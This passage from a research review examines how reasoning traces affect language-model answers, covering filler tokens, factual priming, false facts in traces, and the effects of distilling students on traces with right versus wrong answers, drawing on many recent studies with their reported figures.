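The model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, it answered 2019. In its own trace, it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run, yet it then gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered correctly after the long filler, but not after the single sentence.

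On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,048 tokens, but results then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Reading Between the Dots* when they put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 54% to about 72% on questions that combine recall with arithmetic, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, but the gains levelled off or reversed with very long filler.

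Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with its own traces, over slightly smaller sets of questions. The filler therefore accounts for most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. Real traces had a clearer advantage on a summary measure that covers every k up to 100 and weights larger k more heavily. No length of filler matched them on this measure, so their content must also contribute.

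### Recalling related facts

Traces for simple factual questions rarely contain derivations. They tend to list candidate answers, mention related facts or describe a plan for searching. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, which they call factual priming, and tested the idea in four steps:

1. A language model extracted the self-contained factual statements from each trace.
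2. It removed statements that only repeated information from the question.
3. It removed statements that gave away the answer, checking for both the correct answer and the one the model had originally given.
4. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the question again with the remaining list, either in place of its trace or as part of the prompt with reasoning off.

In both versions, the facts produced considerably better results than a control that replaced them with meaningless text of similar length, even with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions, using the list as the trace matched the results of full reasoning with far less text.

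The third step leaves some doubt because it kept statements that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. When a stricter filter removed every statement that mentioned the correct answer, the benefit shrank, but the facts still clearly outperformed the meaningless text.

With reasoning off, the model wrongly answered that the tenth king of Nepal was Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, its trace listed ten kings, and the filter removed the statement identifying the tenth. When reasoning was turned off again and the remaining facts were put in the prompt, the model correctly answered Birendra. Given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. A list like this may also help by ruling out nine wrong answers.

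Models do not necessarily write the traces that would help them most. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 points on Natural Questions, both sets of factual questions. The same instruction did not help on the MATH benchmark, where three of the four models tested became less accurate.

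### Traces that contain a false fact

The priming experiment used the facts the model had written, whether or not they were true. To find out whether false facts affect the answer, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check every extracted fact by web search. They discarded traces that stated no facts or contained facts it could not confirm or refute. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. In the football example, A and D would be clean and B would be hallucinated.

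On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The audit used the filtered facts, so these gaps do not come from traces that simply stated a wrong answer.

The labels may be less reliable than they appear. The checker had to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so true but obscure facts could count as hallucinations. The researchers checked only 20 labels by hand, ten of each kind, and agreed with all of them. With only ten "false" labels checked, the error rate for those labels could still be up to about a quarter. Traces with more facts are also more likely to be labelled hallucinated, because one false fact is enough. If each fact has a 5% chance of being false, the chance of that label is about 10% for a trace with two facts and 40% for one with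 ten.

Hard questions could also cause both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They left out questions where both groups were always right or always wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the accuracy of the hallucinated traces against that of the clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

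This comparison controls for question difficulty. The difference appears much smaller in the slopes than in the pooled EntityQuestions figures, so a large part of the pooled gap probably came from hard questions. Even the remaining difference may be overstated, because random variation in the clean-trace accuracies lowers the slope on its own. With only ten clean traces, a true accuracy of 50% will often appear as 40% or 60%. Averaging the differences between the two groups would avoid this problem.

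Traces for the same question can also differ in ways that affect both the facts and the answer. In one run, the model might confuse two people with similar names at the start, which leads it to state false facts and give a wrong answer. Removing one of the false facts would not correct the confusion. Yu and colleagues point out that the audit cannot show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers observed those facts and did not insert them.

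### Inserting errors on purpose

An experiment on this question would take a clean trace, change one true statement to a false one, and have the model continue from there. Two studies have done something similar, with very different results, but neither tested recall from memory.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B a list of facts about invented names and asked questions that required following two to six links between them. They changed the result of one step in the model's trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 88.2% of 873 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the altered step implied. When they instead left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that step, the rate was 76.9%.

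In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata inserted false mathematical statements, wrong steps and irrelevant text into the traces of nine open reasoning models as they worked on mathematics, science and logic problems. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Early insertions did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The test used only problems that every model had already solved, which probably makes recovery look easier than it would be on harder ones.

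Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the trace so far, even though this added no false information. The paraphrased traces expressed doubt less often, and so did the original model's continuations. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the models became less likely to check their own reasoning.

The tasks may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the lookup task, each step determined the next, and the required numbered steps left little room to go back. A model solving a mathematics problem can notice that a statement conflicts with the problem and rework the result. When a model recalls a fact without documents, it can check a false statement only against its memory. It might reject the statement or build on it, and these experiments cannot show which is more common.

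### Choosing the clean traces

A developer could use the link between clean traces and correct answers without knowing what causes it. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with the 100 samples they already had for each question. They calculated the chance of a correct answer for a trace picked at random from all the samples, from those that stated facts, and from those whose stated facts were all correct.

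| Traces to choose from | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA Verified, about two thirds of the gain came from choosing traces that stated any facts, correct or not. Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 points there and 1.4 points on EntityQuestions.

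Training a model on clean traces might not help as much as selecting them. Selection leaves the model unchanged and only requires that true statements and correct answers tend to occur together. The model may produce both when it is on the right track, even if the statements don't contribute to the answer. Training helps only if the model learns to write truer traces about new questions and those traces improve its answers. Fine-tuning could instead teach it to list facts confidently on subjects it knows little about. Selection also uses web searches to check the facts for each question, while the trained model would have to answer from memory.

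In an article about the research, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) suggest that future work could reward factually supported steps during training. Wang and colleagues tested a different approach, training on questions where thinking helps or hurts.

### Certainty stated in the trace

Traces also express confidence and doubt, which could indicate which statements to trust. *Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026), a short AAAI conference paper, examined this in biographies written by models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A language model removed sentences about planning from the traces and labelled the rest as high certainty, low certainty or speculation. Xu then broke the traces and biographies into individual facts, checked them against Wikipedia, and matched the facts in each biography to supporting sentences in its trace.

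Facts stated with high certainty in the trace were more likely to appear in the biography. But the models included uncertain and speculative facts only somewhat less often, so expressing doubt about a fact did not reliably keep it out. Facts stated with more certainty were somewhat more likely to be true, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Xu calls the results preliminary and gives no figures for them. The study is also observational, so a model may include a fact because it is well known, regardless of the certainty expressed in the trace.

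Removing facts with uncertain support could make the biographies more accurate but less complete. The models could also check their own facts, but seeing the full trace made them easier to mislead, even about facts they could judge correctly in isolation. A small separate model trained to detect false facts did best when it saw both the fact and the matching sentences from the trace.

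## Do the traces a model imitates need to reach the right answer?

Answer filtering, which keeps only traces that reach the right answer, is popular because checking a final answer is much easier than checking every statement in a trace. In several experiments since 2025, student models usually did somewhat better when trained on traces with right answers, but traces with wrong answers often provided most of the same benefit. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and none of it tests factual recall.

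### The case for filtering

Fine-tuning a student model on reasoning traces also teaches it the errors they contain, so developers want traces with few errors. An output with a wrong answer contains at least one error. Traces that reach the right answer can also contain errors, but they should have fewer on average, and Gekhman and colleagues' results on factual recall suggest the same.

Removing traces with incorrect final answers before training is routine. For example, *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), which describes a large set of mathematics traces, reports removing them from the part of the data in which the model runs code. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) calls data filtered this way "a clean training signal", but criticises the filter for discarding so many of the model's attempts.

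### Training only on wrong answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu and colleagues (not the group that surveyed 58 sources) tested what happens when the filter keeps traces with wrong answers instead of right ones. They took 3,000 random mathematics problems and had Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, write 16 traces for each. An automatic checker sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. The researchers then fine-tuned student models on each set separately and gave them five mathematics tests, averaging the scores over 16 attempts per problem.

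They did this with two loss functions, the standard one and a newer one that sums −p instead of −log p. For each token, the gradient of the newer loss is p times that of the standard loss, so unlikely tokens have less influence. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Student | Before training | Standard loss, correct traces | Standard loss, incorrect traces | −p loss, correct traces | −p loss, incorrect traces |
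|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 29.6 | 29.0 |

Overall, students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces. That figure is a little flattering, because the students could already solve some problems before training. A better measure is the share of the improvement that remains:

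(accuracy with incorrect traces − accuracy before) / (accuracy with correct traces − accuracy before).

The share of improvement kept with incorrect traces came to 94.7%, but it varied between students. Under the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with incorrect traces than with correct ones, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept only 79% of its improvement. The average also gives the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME the same weight as 2,000 problems from MATH. On MATH alone, the Llama model scored 59.8% with correct traces and 54.6% with incorrect ones.

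The pattern held when Yu and colleagues used a teacher from another model family, trained on science questions, or tested the students on science, programming and general multiple-choice questions. It also held for traces written with thinking on, though the 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5% when trained on correct traces and 44.4% when trained on incorrect ones. For these longer traces, the choice of loss could affect scores far more than the correctness of the answers did. Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.4% with the standard loss and 17.0% with the −p loss.

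In another experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether incorrect traces help when correct ones are scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when five incorrect traces were added for each correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. The added traces also made the training set six times larger, and because each run went through its data 15 times, the model received six times as much training. The comparison shows that adding 2,560 incorrect traces is better than adding none. Measuring how much their errors lower the score would require a third run with 2,560 additional correct traces instead.

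### What a student can learn from a wrong trace

Yu and colleagues explain these results with their Behavioral Hypothesis. They propose that distillation mainly teaches a student model to organise knowledge it already has into a long, orderly solution, and that the particular facts and calculations in the traces matter less.

One example is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each fraction simplifies to (n + 1)/n, with n running from 1 to 501, and almost everything cancels to leave 502. In the incorrect trace, the teacher model ran n from 2 to 502 and got 503/2, but it still wrote out the terms and cancelled them correctly. A student model that imitates this trace is trained on a useful method applied to the wrong numbers.

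The students' scores over repeated attempts fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 16.0% of the MATH problems on an average attempt but solved 80.4% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces under the standard loss raised these figures to 56.8% and 86.3%, and training on incorrect traces raised them to 54.2% and 87.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the student reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Some of it may come from basic habits, such as finishing the solution and stating the answer in the expected format, which the student can learn as well from incorrect traces as from correct ones.

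Yu and colleagues also tested the students on the training problems. After training on incorrect traces, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on these problems, close to the 36.4% it reached with correct traces. If it had memorised the answers it saw, its score should have fallen.

This rules out wholesale memorisation, but a single accuracy figure could still hide some memorised errors. The teacher made 16 attempts at each problem, and if its wrong answers differed, none of them would appear often in the training data. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that another model's wrong answers to mathematics problems were highly varied on some problems, while on others the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. A student would be more likely to memorise a repeated error, and Yu and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for problems where the teacher repeated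 its errors.

A further test used only problems that a student's base model already answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on many traces for these few problems improved the models about as much as training on traces for the 3,000 random problems. The students could already solve these problems, so new answers can't explain much of the improvement.

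### How much error is tolerable

The incorrect traces in this study came from a competent teacher, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many were nearly correct. Their results therefore apply best to traces with an isolated error. Two other studies deliberately added errors to test how far models tolerate them in the traces they imitate.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, which raised its average score on four tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then replaced digits in the traces with random ones, producing statements like "1+1=3". With half of the digits replaced, the model trained on them still scored 64.2%, and with 70% replaced it scored 62.0%. With every digit replaced, the score fell to 2.7%.

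Li and colleagues also found that shuffling all the steps in each trace was harmful. The student scored 56.1%, so the training no longer helped. They conclude that structure matters and content does not, but the 2.7% result shows that content does matter past some point. A student can apparently learn despite a lot of noise as long as enough correct arithmetic remains.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested errors that are more like bad reasoning than noise. They asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to write thoroughly flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with traces that reached the right answer. A student with 2 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B, scored as follows:

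| Training traces | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| All with right answers | 23% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| All thoroughly flawed | 8% |
| Ordinary attempts with wrong answers | 19% |

The student scored 12% without worked examples before training, so training entirely on flawed traces made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong attempts hurt its performance about as much as training on a set in which one trace in four was thoroughly flawed.

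To find out why ordinary attempts do so little harm, Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers from each of two teachers. The errors were minor in six of the ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma and seven of the ten from Qwen. Four of the right-answer traces from Gemma and two from Qwen were fundamentally flawed. One of these, on the number of ways to choose four courses under certain rules, counted the same three programmes three times and arrived at nine, which happens to be correct. Forty traces are too few for reliable percentages, but they show that the final answer can be a poor indicator of the quality of the steps.

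*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a less favourable finding, that early errors typically carried through to the end in 601 traces with wrong answers. The two findings are compatible, because whether a trace consists of "mostly sound steps" depends on whether one judges its method or its statements. In the product of fractions, the method is sound, but nearly every number after the wrong starting point is wrong.

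### Right answers compared with wrong ones

Four groups besides Yu and colleagues have trained the same student model separately on traces with right answers and traces with wrong answers. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of each. Chandra and colleagues ran the comparison on MATH, the easier word problems of GSM8K, short Python programs (MBPP), and Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target.

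In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied weak-to-strong distillation, in which the teacher is smaller or less accurate than the student. They took one trace per problem from the teacher. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) distilled DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competitive programming problems and judged their correctness with unit tests, which run the code and check its output.

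| Study | Student | Test | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Average of four mathematics tests | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of four mathematics tests and one science test | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | Same | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | Same | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 23% | 19% |
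| | Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 38% | 40% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 29% | 26% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | Countdown | 36% | 16% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.0% | 52.3% |

Training on traces with right answers gives better results than training on traces with wrong ones in seven of the nine rows. The Countdown result is especially clear. Each set had 7,131 traces, and the gap was similar for the two other students that Chandra and colleagues trained. They suggest that the puzzle needs an exact sequence of operations, so a student learns less from a trace that misses the target.

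*Shape of Thought* is better known for a different comparison, in which training on wrong-answer traces beat training on correct solutions written by people. On GSM8K, for example, Gemma-2-2B scored only 29% after training on the human solutions. But this result is weak evidence about the effect of correctness, because the two sets also differ in style. Before training, the student could predict the model-written traces much better than the human solutions. Training on Gemma's paraphrases of the human MATH solutions, rather than the originals, raised the student's score from 17% to 20%.

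Yuan and colleagues also trained on all the traces together, which tests the filter as developers use it. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.02% with all traces, 53.18% with only the correct ones and 50.28% with only the incorrect ones. (The paper's text gives 53.53% for the correct traces, but the five scores in its table average 53.18%.) Filtering also raised the smallest student's score by 5.2 points and the largest student's by 1.1. It helped even though the filtered sets were smaller and left out every problem the teacher had failed.

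The smallest student, which benefited most, also had the weakest teacher. A weak teacher's wrong traces may contain more serious errors, which would fit the results for thoroughly flawed traces. Because larger students also had stronger teachers, this comparison can't separate the effect of student size from that of teacher strength.

### What else the filter removes

In the LiveCodeBench row, training on traces with wrong answers beats training on traces with right answers by more than five points, which is hard to explain if correctness is the only difference between the two sets. Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems. Any filter based on answers tends to produce this imbalance. Suppose a teacher attempts an easy problem and a hard one 16 times each, and succeeds 90% of the time on the first and 10% on the second. On average, the filter keeps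 14.4 traces for the easy problem and 1.6 for the hard one, and discards 1.6 for the easy problem and 14.4 for the hard one.

The GSM8K result has a similar weakness. The teacher produced wrong answers for only 594 problems, presumably the harder ones, while the 594 right-answer traces were a random sample. For MATH, Chandra and colleagues used a right-answer and a wrong-answer trace for the same problem where they could, and training on the right-answer traces worked better.

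The two sets that Yu and colleagues compared also differed in their mix of easy and hard problems. But their student models learned about as much from easy problems as from random ones, so this difference probably didn't hide a large benefit from right answers. Hard problems seem to matter more in the programming data, where Ahmad and colleagues saw the largest gains from adding varied and difficult problems.

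Filtering also shrinks the dataset. Ahmad and colleagues' student model scored 54.1% when trained on all 445,618 solutions and 47.0% when trained on only the 151,251 correct ones. Some of that difference must come from size and some from difficulty, and some may come from the filter itself. Training on a random sample of 151,251 solutions would have helped separate these causes.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an open project to find good training data for reasoning models, compared filtered answers with a random sample. For mathematics, the team generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and averaged its scores over eight tests in mathematics, programming and science. The average was 41.6% with random selection, 40.0% with only answers that a GPT model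 had verified, and 41.9% with the full, unfiltered set. No filter clearly beat using every answer for programming and science questions either, so the project stopped filtering answers.

With an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. The main filtering experiments used only the smaller size, so their findings may not apply to larger students.

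Some of the damage may come from the checker. A program that compares answers can fail to recognise a correct answer in a complicated expression, and it can't grade a proof at all. When Guha and colleagues removed proof questions from the earlier dataset, the student's average fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. When they checked mathematics answers with a rule-based program instead of a language model, 83,000 examples remained instead of 114,000, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 44.0% to 22.7%. These results are evidence against unreliable checkers and smaller datasets, but not necessarily against accurate filters.

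The sets also differ in the length of their traces. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to write shorter traces by keeping only as much of each trace as a non-reasoning model needed to find the answer. Trained on all 1,000 traces, the model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another competition. When trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The filter mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems, which Fan and colleagues argue explains the lower scores.

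The evidence for that explanation is weak. The filtered set was less than half the size of the unfiltered one. Each competition also has only 30 problems, so the AIME difference is two problems and the HMMT difference is six. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model with the full method scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. That HMMT score differs by about 20 points from the other measurement of the same method, as much as the difference attributed to filtering. The model had scored 73.3% on AIME before this training, so training on either set made it less accurate on AIME.

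Results that favour filtering can also depend on a few test problems. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on traces with right answers scored 3.2 points higher on average, but 2.5 of those points came from three AIME problems. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the largest student model gained 1.1 points from filtering, nearly all from two problems in a 40-problem competition where it attempted each problem once. The smallest student's gain is more convincing, because its score also rose from 71.2% to 79.0% on a set of 500 problems.

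A developer can keep the filter while correcting for some of these side effects. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) mentions DART-Math, a method that shifts filtered data back towards harder problems. Having the teacher make more attempts at those problems would do the same, as long as it can solve them at all.

### Why the results do not carry over to facts

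These studies measure problem solving, so they do not show that false facts in training data are harmless. Their closest tests of factual knowledge are multiple-choice benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which also require reasoning and list the right answer among the options. None trained a student model on wrong answers to factual questions and then tested its recall.

There are good reasons to expect a different result for factual questions. A student that learns from a flawed solution to one mathematics problem can apply the method to the next problem and calculate a new answer. To answer a question about the first World Cup, the student needs to remember the answer itself. If it learns "Argentina" from trace D, the trace contains no general method that could make up for the error. A model may also memorise a false fact that appears in many traces, whereas random errors in arithmetic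 tend to differ from one trace to the next.

Student models can also write false statements in their traces that test scores don't reveal. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited the traces of a base model and a distilled one on 784 medical questions that both answered correctly. Among the steps that could be judged, 22.1% of the base model's and 37.5% of the distilled model's were wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found, using simple synthetic mathematics problems, that even models trained on valid traces can write invalid steps alongside right answers.

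Unfiltered data could also make the student less likely to abstain. If the teacher never abstains, its traces will include confident wrong answers, and the student will learn to answer similar questions the same way. Answer filtering would at least remove those examples.

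## Does training on accurate traces make a model write accurate traces?

Developers who filter traces by their answers often hope that the student will also learn to reason accurately. Two research groups studied tasks where a program can check each step, and found that training on accurate traces usually made the student's traces more accurate, at least on familiar problems. A third group audited traces about medicine and found that a student that imitated a more accurate teacher gave better answers but wrote less accurate steps.

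### Finding facts in a supplied text

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) trained models on questions paired with a text containing the answer, which tests reading rather than recall. Each training trace named the type of question and then quoted the fact needed to answer it. For example, one question asks where else a man worked while he was at Haigazian University. The correct trace labels the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the line about his job at the History Museum of Armenia. The incorrect trace gives a wrong label and quotes an irrelevant job, but the training example still ends with the right answer.

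The researchers trained each model separately with correct traces, with incorrect traces and without traces. They used three datasets: CoTemp QA, about events that overlap in time; MARCO, which pairs real search queries with web passages; and bAbI, which tests simple deduction. The table shows percentages on the test questions. In the last two columns, the first figure is for training on correct traces and the second is for training on incorrect ones.

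| Dataset | Student | Answers right, no traces | Answers right, correct traces | Answers right, incorrect traces | Question type right | Quoted fact right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1 / 20.4 | 79.0 / 56.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 / 18.8 | 79.4 / 73.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 60.0 / 21.6 | 81.2 / 75.5 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4 / 6.9 | 40.6 / 52.5 |
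| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9 / 20.0 | 21.4 / 43.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 60.6 / 17.8 | 24.7 / 0 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7 / 3.5 | 24.7 / 0 |

Training on correct traces made the first step, naming the question type, more accurate in every row, by 20 to 58 points. Models trained only on correct traces still named the type correctly at most 62% of the time. The second step also improved on CoTemp QA and bAbI, but on MARCO the models quoted the right passage more often after training on wrong passages. It is hard to see how they could have learned this from that training. Their traces were longer after it, so they may have matched the right passage more often by quoting more text.

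On bAbI, a right answer was weak evidence of a correct trace. A model trained on correct traces gave the right answer with a flawed trace on 71.5% of the questions, and with a correct trace on only 22.6%.

Incorrect traces led to better answers than correct ones in three of the seven rows, although the difference for Qwen3-1.7B on bAbI is only three questions. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learn the structure of the traces and ignore their meaning. That would explain why both small models scored about the same on CoTemp QA with incorrect traces as with none, but not why correct traces did worse than no traces, especially as the small models quoted the right fact nearly 80% of the time. With the 8-billion-parameter model, correct traces led to better answers than incorrect ones.

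Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers tend to occur together in the models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant association and concluded that the two are independent, though the test could have missed one.

Traces that improve answers may be hard for people to check. On CoTemp QA, training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces gave the most accurate answers for most of the models tested. But when separate groups of 25 people rated how well each kind of trace explained the answer, R1's traces averaged 3.3 out of 5 and the two-step traces averaged 4.9.

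### Arithmetic with checkable steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on word problems from a generator called iGSM. A problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then ask for the number of organs in each salt marsh. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check every step. A trace is valid if it

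- defines each quantity before using it,
- calculates each quantity from the inputs that the problem prescribes,
- gets the arithmetic right, and
- ends with the quantity in the question.

The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested on harder ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for different kinds of training trace.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
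|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, needed steps only | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Valid, with unneeded steps | 98.9 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with another problem's trace | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

When the training traces were valid, nearly every right answer on familiar problems came with a valid trace. On harder problems, the share of right answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to see the mistake.

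In one such trace, the problem defines a quantity as 7 more than the number of organs in each owl, but the model adds 7 to the number of cells in each owl. Both numbers are 0, so the answer is still right. Coincidences like this are common in iGSM because its arithmetic wraps around after 22, which leaves only 23 possible values. The 31.6% figure may therefore be higher than it would be with ordinary arithmetic.

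Non-minimal traces are valid but include quantities that the question does not need. After training only on these, the model included nearly all the unneeded quantities in its own traces. Only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems were free of them, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training. This suggests that the model partly copies conciseness from its training data, whereas earlier researchers had taken concise solutions as a sign that it plans which steps it needs. The model mostly maintained its answer accuracy. Its higher score on 23-operation problems is weak evidence of a benefit, since two runs with ordinary traces differed by about as much.

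Puduppully and colleagues also changed the question to ask about a different quantity in the same problem. Even the model trained on minimal traces then sometimes calculated quantities needed only for the original question. In problems with many irrelevant statements, changing the question raised the share of right answers with unneeded steps from 1.3% to 9.6%.

Swapped traces come from an unrelated problem. The model trained on them never wrote a valid trace but still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly. Most of those were short, and the model without any trace did better, at 88%. So the model was probably solving short problems without using the swapped traces.

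Scrambled traces did help. The words and numbers in their opening sentences are jumbled, but the rest is intact. With the first 30% scrambled, the model scored 75% at 15 operations, compared with 25% with no trace. None of its traces passed the check, partly because a jumbled opening makes the whole trace invalid even if every later step is useful.

### A more accurate teacher and a less accurate student

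In both of those tasks, the question contains the information needed for each step, but a medical trace also depends on facts the model has to recall. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues tested whether a student model learns to state such facts accurately when it imitates a teacher's traces on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams.

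The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2 and the student was Qwen3-8B, both with thinking mode off. For each of 10,178 training questions, the researchers collected two teacher traces that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned the student on these 20,356 traces and tested it on 1,273 other questions.

The training improved the usual measures of accuracy and calibration. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% when the model answered each question once, and from 74.7% to 84.1% when it answered 64 times and the most common answer counted. Expected calibration error fell from 0.096 to 0.034.

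Jiang and colleagues checked the traces by splitting one per question into steps. They gave a language model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the right answer and one step at a time, and told it to label each step correct, wrong or uncertain, ignoring the step's tone. Excluding uncertain steps, it labelled 17.3% of the teacher's steps wrong, 30.6% of the original student's and 50.3% of the distilled student's. Averaged by question, the share labelled wrong was 16.1 points higher for the distilled student than for the original (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7).

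The distilled student's traces were also shorter, and by the judge's counts, correct steps per trace fell from 5.6 to 3.2. Wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the loss of correct steps explains only part of the rise in the percentage of wrong steps.

The 50.3% figure does not mean that half of the student's claims were false, because a flagged step can contain several claims, only one of which is false. In one example, both students chose the right option, but while discussing another option the distilled student confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

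### Why the answers improved anyway

Training mostly helped the student choose among answers it was already giving. Under majority voting, the student gained 159 correct answers and lost 40. For 123 of the 159, the right option had been the second most common answer before training. The right option's average vote share rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%, but this was enough to change the outcome of many close votes.

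The steps got worse on both easy and hard questions. Flagged steps rose by 15.1 points on questions that the original student already answered correctly by majority vote. They rose by 19.3 points on questions where the right option had come second in the vote, even though these questions supplied most of the new right answers.

Filtering out traces with wrong answers would not remove the problem, because all the training traces had already passed such a filter. Filtering the student's own traces this way would not be enough either, because the gap remained (22.1% against 37.5%) on questions that both models answered correctly. A developer who used those filtered traces to train another model would include many of the false statements in its training data.

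### Could the judge be wrong?

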